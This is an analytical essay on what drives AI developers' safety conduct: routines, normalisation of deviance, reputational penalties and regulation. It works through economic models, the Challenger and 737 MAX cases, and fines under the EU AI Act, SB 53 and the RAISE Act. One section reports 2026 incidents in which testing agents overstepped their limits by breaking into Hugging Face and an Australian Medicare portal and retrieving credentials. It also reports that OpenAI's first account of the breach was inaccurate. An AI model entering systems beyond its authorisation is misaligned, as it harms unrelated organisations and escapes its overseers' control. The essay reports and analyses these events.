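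Routines can protect safety by outlasting the people who introduced them. Staff may still run a test because it is on the list, even after the researcher who insisted on it in 2024 has left and the managers who agreed to it have stopped caring. Routines can also mislead. The laboratory study *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* warns that performance can suffer badly when people automatically apply a familiar sequence of actions in a situation it doesn't suit. For example, tests designed for a chatbot may reveal little about an AI agent that works unsupervised for days.

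Practice can make an old routine look better than it is. Studies of aircraft factories found that the labour cost of the nth airframe was roughly

Cₙ = C₁ · n^(−a),

where C₁ is the cost of the first one and a measures how fast people learn. Suppose the same formula applies to safety tests with a = 0.32, so that each doubling of experience cuts the cost by a fifth. After 16 runs, an old test costs 41% of what it did at first. A new test that is 30% cheaper at every level of experience will still cost 70% more than the old one on its first run. Staff who compare today's costs keep the old test and never get the practice that would make the new one cheaper. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. A patient profit maximiser would switch if it expected to run the test a few dozen times.

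Nelson and Winter warned that their theory, which fits companies that make the same product for years, doesn't neatly fit research laboratories. An AI developer is partly a research laboratory, so routines are likely to be a better guide to how it tests and releases models, which it does every few months, than to what its researchers invent.

### Allison and the missile sites in Cuba

The political scientist Graham Allison applied similar ideas to governments in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In his rational-actor model, a state behaves like one person choosing the best means to its ends. In his organisational model, its conduct is the output of large organisations running their standard procedures. (He added a model of bargaining between officials who want different things.)

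The Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in great secrecy. But its crews built the launch sites without camouflage and in the layout they used at home, and American spy planes photographed the sites. A rational actor who wanted secrecy would have hidden them. On the organisational model, the crews built the sites as they had learned to in the Soviet Union, where they had never needed to hide them.

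An analyst who writes "OpenAI decided" or "Google wants" is using the rational-actor model. If a developer publishes a strict policy and then releases an update with little testing, this analyst will suspect hypocrisy. An analyst using the organisational model would ask which team released the update and what was on its checklist. A team might use the same checklist for a translation tool and a model that can find security flaws, although a profit maximiser would test the more dangerous model harder.

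Even a profit maximiser might choose fixed procedures, because thinking through every case takes time. Routine behaviour is evidence against profit maximisation only if a company loses more by following the routine than it would spend on deciding afresh.

### What uniform prices cost American shops

Data from retail chains give a rough estimate of that loss. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, compared the prices chains charged in different stores with estimates of how strongly each store's customers reacted to price. Most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charged nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers and local competitors varied widely. The median chain made an estimated $16 million less profit a year than it would have made with optimal prices.

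A simple model shows how such a habit can last. If sales fall by e% when the price rises by 1%, e is constant, and each item costs the store c, the most profitable price is c·e/(e − 1). An item that costs $1 should sell for $2 in a store where e is 2, and for $1.50 where e is 3. A chain that charges $1.70 in both stores is 15% below the best price in the first and 13% above it in the second, but loses only 3% to 4% of its profit on the item. Profit changes little near its peak, so managers may never notice the loss.

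DellaVigna and Gentzkow highlighted managerial inertia as one explanation for retail chains charging nearly the same prices across their stores. They also found that differences in average prices between chains broadly matched the profit-maximising benchmark. Assuming profit maximisation therefore predicted a chain's general price level fairly well but its prices in a particular town badly. If AI developers are similar, profit may largely determine the size of a safety budget, while routine determines how staff test a particular model.

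Uniform prices may not be a mistake, however. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of 11 million store-level observations of digital camera sales across 1,600 local markets. The study concluded that national pricing can be more profitable than local pricing, depending on the competition a retailer faces. A chain with one national price can't easily undercut a local rival, which may help both to keep their prices up. In that case, local pricing would not have earned the full $16 million. Estimating what habit costs an AI developer would be harder still, since nobody knows the most profitable amount of safety testing.

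### How safety procedures begin and spread

Safety frameworks are an attempt to turn caution into a routine. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first developer tried it that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

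Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field become alike for three reasons: governments and powerful partners press them to, managers who don't know what works copy others who seem successful, and professionals carry practices from one employer to the next. All three may have helped to spread safety frameworks and model cards. Model cards are short documents that describe what a model is for and how it performed in tests. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed them in a 2019 paper, and leading developers now commonly publish something similar.

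If developers mainly imitate one another, they will probably copy the visible parts of a framework more readily than the expensive ones. METR's count of twelve frameworks fits this. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests. But a profit maximiser would also leave out the expensive parts, and some companies did more than copy. Cohere's framework, for instance, covers malware and discriminatory outputs, while most of the others cover biological weapons.

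Some practices never become routine. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with nine people from AI companies and three outside experts about attempts to involve the public in developing AI. The interviewees thought public involvement could make AI more beneficial to society, but it was expensive, and efforts within each company were scattered. The members of the public who took part had no power over decisions. Safety tests may have taken hold more firmly because a framework ties them to a recurring event, such as the release of a model.

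### How routines lapse

Shipping products is also a routine, and a deadline can bring it into conflict with testing. Suppose a developer's tests take ten days, but its managers have announced a release in seven. They can postpone the release or shorten the tests. If they shorten the tests and nothing goes wrong, the next team has a precedent for seven days, and staff lose practice in whatever they skipped. A profit maximiser would restore the full tests after the rush if they were worth their cost. A satisficing company may never reconsider, because it has seen no failure, so the ten-day tests can end without anyone deciding to end them.

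Staff can also follow a procedure while defeating its purpose. The essay *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023) argues that employees who don't believe in a risk will try to get around the rules meant to control it, especially if earlier rules wasted their time. It describes a conversation with a former biology laboratory worker, who said that leaders there tried to get their work into the lowest safety category they could argue for. This is one person's recollection from another field, but people at an AI developer have a similar incentive and might be tempted to conclude that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold.

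Pausing is especially hard to make routine because developers rarely get to practise it. According to the essay, employees with nothing to do worry about losing their jobs and put pressure on managers, so a company needs to tell them beforehand what they would work on during a pause.

If managers look for improvements only after a failure, outsiders can help by finding failures before they do harm. In October 2026, OpenAI extended the monitoring of its internal AI agents after outside researchers had tested it.

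### Normalisation of deviance

Routines can also make an organisation more reckless. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, shows how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers recorded the damage, but each shuttle came back safely, and people at NASA gradually came to accept the erosion. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather, and managers overruled them.

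Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the breach as normal. She found that those who approved the Challenger launch had followed procedure and sincerely thought it safe. NASA is a government agency, so it didn't drift towards disaster in pursuit of its own profit.

Small steps can add up. Suppose reviewers consider two unresolved warnings acceptable, but under deadline pressure they always let through one more than their limit. After each uneventful release, they raise the limit by half a warning, halfway to the number they just accepted. After ten releases, they consider seven warnings acceptable. In the same way, a developer that would never choose Kovarik's option A, with its 10% chance of destroying the world, might reach the same level of risk by adding one percentage point with each model.

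Past success is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Shuttles had completed 24 missions before Challenger's last flight. Even if each mission had carried a 4% chance of destruction, there would have been a 38% chance of completing all 24.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues applied Vaughan's idea to AI developers and identified four causes of drift. Pressure to ship forces people who want caution to prove that a release is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe. Uneventful releases give false assurance about the next model. Dividing a company into teams keeps warnings from people with the authority to act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. Finally, outside overseers lose their independence. Barkett and colleagues concluded that a developer could complete every step of its safety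 process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens within the process.

### Do the comparisons with past disasters hold?

Barkett and colleagues base their argument on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Challenger is the closest match to AI development because NASA, like AI developers, kept launching a new technology under time pressure and was reassured by each success. But NASA's engineers could measure the erosion of a seal and compare it with a design that allowed none. AI researchers often can't tell whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning sign, and until 2023 they had no written safety frameworks to depart from.

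Three Mile Island fits less well. Barkett and colleagues describe years of minor anomalies that operators had learned to handle with informal workarounds, but the reactor that melted had been in commercial service for only three months, so any long drift must have taken place elsewhere in the nuclear industry. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead that small faults in a complex and tightly connected system will sooner or later combine in ways nobody expects. The comparison does hold in one respect, because the operators misread what was happening inside the reactor and AI developers have similar trouble seeing inside their models.

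The 737 MAX is the closest match for how AI companies oversee themselves. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and AI developers similarly write and enforce their own frameworks. The cases differ in that the FAA was an established regulator whose oversight weakened as it came to trust Boeing too much, whereas outside oversight of AI has never been strong.

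Profit also explains more of the Boeing case than of the other two. Modifying the old 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The new flight-control software that caused the crashes relied on a single sensor. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, blame business pressure for Boeing's suppression of safety work on that software. Boeing told regulators that the system had performed well in a military tanker, although it worked differently in the 737 MAX. After the crashes, the fleet was grounded for well over a year, so if Boeing was maximising profit, it misjudged the risk badly.

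All three cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often the same conditions lead to one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in all five industries it covered, from healthcare to rail. The more common the conditions are, the less they help to predict which organisation will fail. Suppose 90% of organisations heading for disaster have these conditions, and so do 80% of the rest. An analyst who put the chance that a developer was heading for disaster at 5% should raise it only to 5.6% after finding the conditions there.

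Barkett and colleagues propose looking for drift before a disaster by studying how developers revise their safety frameworks. Revisions should follow new safety information if developers are learning, but loosen the rules after competitors' moves if they are normalising deviance. A profit maximiser might also loosen its rules when a competitor catches up, however. To separate habit from calculation, researchers would need cases in which loosening a rule earned the company nothing, or in which the expected cost of an accident rose sharply. In the second case, a profit maximiser would tighten its rules, while a company drifting by habit would wait until something went wrong.

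## When does reputation restrain a developer?

Customers can punish a careless developer by leaving, and a developer that expects this may be careful before anything goes wrong. This can happen even if its managers care only about profit. But it works only if customers find out about the carelessness and have a better company to switch to.

### What a good name is worth

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out the mechanism in 1981. Suppose a company can gain G by cheating, for instance by skipping a safety test it has promised to run. Customers find out with probability p, and the company then loses future business that is worth L today. It behaves well if

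pL > G.

Suppose a company saves $200 million by skipping the test, but loses $100 million of profit every year afterwards if customers find out. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of the lost profit, L, is $100 million/0.10, or $1 billion, so the company runs the test if the chance of being found out is above 20%. If customers forgive it after three years, L falls to about $249 million, and the company runs the test only if that chance is above about 80%.

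The chance is probably low for skipped safety tests, because outsiders usually learn of the omission only if an accident follows and somebody traces it to the missing test. If skipping the test makes an accident 5 percentage points more likely, and investigators would trace four in five such accidents to the omission, then p is 4%. Even with L at $1 billion, the expected loss is $40 million, far less than the $200 million saved.

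Reputation restrains a company less if it doesn't expect to need anyone's trust for long. A firm close to bankruptcy has little future business to protect. A developer that expects to build artificial general intelligence within two years may think its customers' opinions will hardly matter afterwards.

Protecting reputation in this sense is part of profit maximisation, since L is part of the company's value. Caring about esteem for its own sake is a different motive. With a 10% chance of being found out and L at $1 billion, a profit maximiser skips the test. A chief executive runs it if they would give up another $150 million to avoid the risk of disgrace among fellow researchers. The two motives are easiest to tell apart when the people who would disapprove have no money to withhold. Wanting esteem doesn't always make a developer more cautious, though, since some researchers may admire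 a powerful model more than a safe one.

### Why markets punish fraud more than pollution

Economists have used share prices to estimate how much ordinary companies lose when misconduct damages their reputation. They measure how far a company's value falls when the press first reports the misconduct, then subtract fines and other legal costs. The remainder is roughly what investors expect the company to lose through lower sales and worse terms from the people it deals with.

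In 1993, Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott studied 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud between 1978 and 1987. The companies lost $60.8 million of market value on average, according to the University of Washington, and legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of that. Karpoff, Lee and Martin, in *The cost to firms of cooking the books*, later studied all 585 firms that the US securities regulator pursued for misleading investors between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. Firms lost more than 7.5 times as much through lower sales and more expensive contracts and financing.

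Companies suffer a much smaller reputational penalty for harming outsiders than for fraud. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but only about as much as the legal penalties would explain. Their sample had 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, according to Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases either. These results are averages, and the samples may be too small to reveal a modest penalty, but they should have revealed one close to the penalty for fraud.

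The likely reason is that the victims of fraud do business with the company. An investor who has been lied to will demand a higher return next time, and a cheated customer will leave. People who live downstream from a polluting paper mill may never buy its paper, and its customers get the same paper whether or not it pollutes.

A catastrophe caused by AI would mostly harm people who have no dealings with the developer. If customers and investors respond to that risk as they do to pollution, reputation will do little to reduce it, and nearly all the pressure on developers to reduce it will have to come from the law. Customers who did care would struggle to judge the risk from experience, since even a reckless developer can easily go years without a disaster.

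The comparison with pollution is too pessimistic in one respect. Buyers can't judge a mill's paper by how much the mill pollutes a river, but an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers might do the same to a customer's, so customers have a selfish reason to pay attention. They have much less reason to care about a danger they don't share, such as a model's willingness to help a terrorist make a pathogen, because it is a poor guide to how well the model will handle their invoices.

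### Whose opinion matters?

A developer has several audiences with different concerns. Business customers can lose money through a faulty model and can pay staff to check it. A consumer with a $20 subscription has little reason to investigate. Recruits can take their skills to a rival, and investors can refuse to fund the next round. Governments are unusual because they both buy from developers and regulate them.

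Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expected a reputation for safety to help a company attract talented staff and customers, but thought it would reward some kinds of research more than others. For example, training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to insult a user, which immediately protects its developer from embarrassment. Of the 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, 39% were about improving such human feedback, and none was about limiting the damage from a model that doesn't act as its developer intends. The companies may have done research on limiting such damage without publishing it. Usefulness explains the pattern just as well as reputation does, because human feedback also makes a chatbot more helpful.

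### Safety as something customers pay for

Most people encounter a developer's models through other companies' products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain as one developer selling access to a language model to several competing firms. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose customer service chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

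The developer moves first, choosing how much to spend on making the model safer. It then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to pay for, and finally they all compete for travellers. An agency's cost per unit of sales is

c = a + b/N^β,

where a is what the cost would be with a perfectly trained model, N is the effective number of training examples used to make the model safe, b is how expensive its remaining errors are, and β is how quickly training reduces them. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the examples halves the cost of errors. The developer's examples help every agency, while an agency's own examples help only itself but suit its work better.

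Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would be best for their joint profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to spend. The developer may spend too little, because it collects only part of what its work is worth to the agencies. Suppose a safer model would save ten agencies $1 million each, and bargaining would give the developer half of the savings, or $5 million, through higher fees. If the safety work costs $7 million, the developer won't do it, although the agencies and the developer would together be $3 million better off.

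In this model, a chatbot's misbehaviour doesn't directly damage the developer's reputation, and the developer isn't liable for the accident. Tsoy defends the assumption by arguing that a developer doesn't fully control how other firms train and use its model, and says that making the developer liable leads to similar results. The assumption is reasonable for a travel agency's chatbot, since an angry traveller will probably blame the agency, but it fits badly when a developer's own agents cause harm during its own tests. Nobody in the supply chain then pays for the accident, so the fees give the developer no reason to prevent it, and only its reputation is at stake.

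Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only frequent, smaller errors that more training data can reduce. For these errors, his result suggests that reputation restrains developers less than the fraud studies imply. Even when customers bear the whole cost of an accident, the developer may do less to prevent it than those customers would jointly pay for.

### The agent incidents of 2026

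In the summer of 2026, AI agents in training or testing entered the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. The models were taking a test of hacking ability with their safeguards weakened, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information they could use in the test.

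OpenAI then searched its older records and found more cases. On 19 June (Australian time), an agent researching medical spending had hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the agency in charge on 10 September, about 12 weeks after the breach and at least four weeks after learning of it, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email the next day.

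OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). But that account was wrong on one point. The email said a review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that open a system. In a statement at the end of September, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026), OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI found no sign that anyone's medical records had been accessed.

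The Australian public heard about the breach from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who complained about the delay of nearly three months (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations, but by the end of September it had not named them, according to Smalley and Greig. The victims may have wanted to remain anonymous, but without their names customers can't easily check how serious the intrusions were.

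The chance of being found out differed greatly between the two OpenAI cases. Hugging Face detected its intruder and published first, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. In the Australian case, OpenAI agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without its email (*OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Information Age, 2026). A company that considered only this breach and cared only about profit might have said nothing.

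But OpenAI had many such cases, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations. If each had only a 3% chance of tracing an intrusion to OpenAI without being told, there was a 95% chance that at least one would. One discovery would have led people to ask about the rest, and a cover-up would have looked much worse than an accident. OpenAI's disclosure therefore fits profit maximisation as well as honesty. The four weeks of silence fit a third explanation, that the company had no routine for telling a foreign government that its software had broken in.

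### Did customers and investors react?

Business customers became warier of AI agents. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live software without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The fall coincided with the news about Hugging Face, though a change in who answered could account for some of it. In September, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) described companies restricting which systems agents could enter and deciding when a person must step in.

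These customers were limiting agents whichever company had made them, which weakens any one developer's incentive to prevent accidents. If an accident costs the industry $1 billion in lost sales and the developer responsible has a third of the market, it loses about $333 million and its rivals lose the rest. Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI also had no obviously safer choice, since Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations too.

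The breaches did not clearly hurt OpenAI's sales. Growth accelerated in the third quarter, when both breaches became public, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The launch of GPT-6 in September brought a surge of sales that could have hidden some losses. Annualised revenue then stalled at about $50 billion in October and November, nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. A delayed loss of trust might have contributed, but people familiar with the matter mostly blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. If they are right, customers reacted much more to a disappointing product than to the breaches.

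Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI confirmed 53 instances of ChatGPT users' images ending up on public image-hosting sites. The fraud studies suggest that harm to customers should hurt a company more than harm to strangers. But 53 cases are too few to test this, given that ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users in the spring.

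Investors' reaction is harder to judge. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in spring 2026, according to City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* (2026), and at $1.25 trillion in its latest financing. OpenAI had to reduce the size of that round and its target valuation, but technology shares were falling at the time and its revenue had stalled. Because OpenAI has no daily share price, nobody can repeat Karpoff and Lott's calculation for the day the news broke. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November, so a future incident there would allow a much better test.

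As for recruits, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused them of gambling with people's lives. His post had more than 164 million views, according to Das and Aryan. Nobody has shown that it made hiring harder for either company, and a researcher who agreed with him would have had few other places to work on the most capable models.

Governments reacted most strongly. Australia set up a task force, held a parliamentary hearing and gained another reason to pass an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to apologise in person. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he promised that the company would notify victims immediately in future, even with partial information, and said it would support mandatory breach reporting. OpenAI was also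 spending more than $500,000 a day checking its agents' activity back to November 2025. A full year at that rate would cost about $180 million, less than 0.4% of its annualised revenue.

The US government, as a buyer, seemed less troubled. Six weeks after the Hugging Face report, the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to a headline in Fortune. But the Pentagon may have made that decision months earlier, and the Australian breach was not yet public.

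OpenAI paused some training and cancelled a model's release in the same months, but it may have done both because the models were hard to control, not to protect its reputation. Its new rule on notifying victims is better evidence that reputation changed its conduct, because OpenAI adopted the rule after a government publicly criticised the company for being slow. That government could also pass laws, so fear of regulation may have mattered as much as the loss of goodwill.

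### Do public scorecards change conduct?

If customers can't see how careful a developer is, someone else can inspect the developer and publish a grade. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Part of the rise came from a new method, in which developers sent in their own reports. But those reports included information the developers had never published, so the index did change what some companies disclosed.

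In the 2025 edition the average fell to 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. The leading developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain nothing from a high one. On this account, L in the inequality is large for a developer that stands out as the worst and close to zero for an average one.

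The AI Safety Index covers conduct more broadly. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade among eight companies was a C+. None scored above a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI more capable than people, and none had in the previous edition either. A developer can raise some of its other marks by publishing a policy or answering a questionnaire, but a credible plan for controlling such AI would require research that nobody has finished.

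A low grade on either index does a developer little harm unless somebody acts on it. A company choosing a coding assistant will mostly compare price and performance, and a C+ looks acceptable if every rival has a C+ or worse. Large buyers could change this by refusing to buy from developers below a certain grade. The Pentagon has 3 million users to supply, so its refusal could cost a developer a lot of revenue.

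## How does regulation change conduct?

If investors treat dangerous AI as they treat pollution, most of the pressure on developers to protect people who aren't their customers will have to come from the law. The law's effect depends on how large the penalties are, how likely a violation is to be detected, and whether the developer considers breaking the law at all.

### Law as a price, a limit or a norm

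The economist Gary Becker was once running late for a student's oral exam and had to choose between a car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the chance and size of a fine against the cost of the car park, and took the space. In a 1968 paper he analysed crime in general this way. A company that treats the law as a price obeys a rule only if

pF > G,

where F is the penalty, p is the probability of having to pay it, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. This is the inequality for reputation, with a fine in place of lost business.

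A company that treats the law as a limit chooses its most profitable legal option, even when the fine for breaking the law is small. In 1982 the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers should break some economic regulations when doing so is profitable. Delaware's courts, however, hold that directors who knowingly have their company break the law violate their duty to it, even if the company profits, and that the business judgment rule doesn't protect them. This duty makes clear rules more effective than vague ones, because a good lawyer can often find a reading of a vague rule that permits what the company wants to do.

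Law can also create norms, if people come to think that what it forbids is wrong. The three models differ most clearly in what they predict when enforcement stops. A company that treats the law as a price starts breaking it straight away, and one that treats it as a limit obeys until the legislature repeals it. If the law has become a norm, staff go on following it even after it is repealed.

Some evidence for the limit model comes from Switzerland, where a few cantons had made voting a legal duty with only symbolic fines. The economist Patricia Funk found that turnout fell significantly when cantons abolished the duty. The fines were too small to explain why people had voted, but many of them didn't keep up the habit once the law was gone.

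A small fine can also weaken an existing norm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, but now felt they were paying for the extra time. A token fine for AI developers could similarly weaken a duty that their staff take seriously, although a company with a legal department may not react as parents do.

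### Pulp mills and chemical plants

Evidence on how regulation changes companies' conduct comes mainly from studies of pollution. In *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton compared 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Regulation had led to the largest and most expensive improvements. But most mills by then polluted less than the law allowed, and differences between countries' rules explained little of the remaining variation between mills. Managers' attitudes and pressure from local people and environmental groups explained more. For example, some mills spent money on reducing smells because neighbours complained.

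These mills don't fit a simple price model, since they faced no fine for pollution within the limit. But some of their extra effort may have been a safety margin. Suppose a mill's daily discharge varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the legal limit is 100. A mill that averages 100 breaks the limit on half of all days. To break it on only about 2% of days, it has to average 80, which looks like going beyond compliance.

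Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that one additional fine on an American pulp mill reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Becker's model predicts this if managers raised their estimate of the probability of punishment. Together, the mill studies suggest that legal penalties set a minimum standard, and that neighbours and managers determine how far a mill goes beyond it. AI developers have less to fear from neighbours, because people living nearby can't tell whether a company has tested a model properly, whereas they can smell a pulp mill.

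Self-regulation without penalties has a poor record. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of practice that all its members had to adopt. At first the program had no outside inspections and no real sanctions for members who ignored the code. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members did not reduce their pollution faster than other chemical companies, and if anything reduced it more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and line of business were also more likely to join.

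Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that participating plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme, but had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents. An accident damages the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may therefore have used the programme to prevent the harms that were expensive for them.

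In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies met President Trump and signed an accord that commits them to "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If developers behave like chemical companies, they will honour the accord most where a failure would hurt their own business.

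### The rules at the end of 2026

Binding rules now exist in Europe and in a few American states. The table gives the main ones for large developers, as described in the European Commission's *Article 101* and two National Law Review guides, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and *New York RAISE Act*.

| Law | Start | Main duties | Maximum fine |
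|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, document models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

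Companies can show that they comply with the EU's rules by signing a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral have signed it. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Elon Musk's X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the law, and has to prove its compliance in some other way.

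European enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal ones on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations. It may open formal cases against both companies in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, quoted in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

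The companies could object that the agents were still in testing, and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act applies once a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market. If the courts reject this reading, Europe's largest fines won't apply to the testing stage, when these incidents happened.

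Illinois will start enforcing similar rules in January 2027 and will add independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Congress hasn't passed a law overriding the states. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a statement that some of them conflict with federal rules. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding requirements on transparency about risks, audits and incident reports. But in November its Democratic sponsor proposed that stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, so a complete override has become less likely.

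### How large are the fines?

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Los Angeles Times report on its prospectus. At that rate, about $90 million a day, the company takes in enough to cover the maximum fine under SB 53 in 16 minutes and New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation in 48 minutes.

The EU caps the fine at 3% of turnover in the preceding financial year, which helps a company that is growing fast. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion, so the maximum fine in 2026 is $138 million. That is a day and a half of revenue at the 2026 rate, compared with 11 days if revenue were flat. If revenue in the second half of 2026 only matches the first half, the maximum fine in 2027 will be $978 million.

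Suppose a developer could save $200 million by skipping a safety test that the law requires. If the fine is $1 million, or even $138 million, skipping the test is profitable even when the regulator is certain to find out. If the maximum fine is $978 million, a profit-maximising developer runs the test when the chance of being fined that amount is above about 20%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the chance of being fined at all would have to be higher.

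State fines apply to each violation, so they can add up. In its complaint against OpenAI, California says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each occasion somehow counted as a separate violation of SB 53, the fines would come to $80 million, about 14 hours of OpenAI's revenue at $50 billion a year. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a June 2026 draft of a federal bill allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, enough to change the decision if the chance of paying it was above 55%.

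### Why obey when the fine is trivial?

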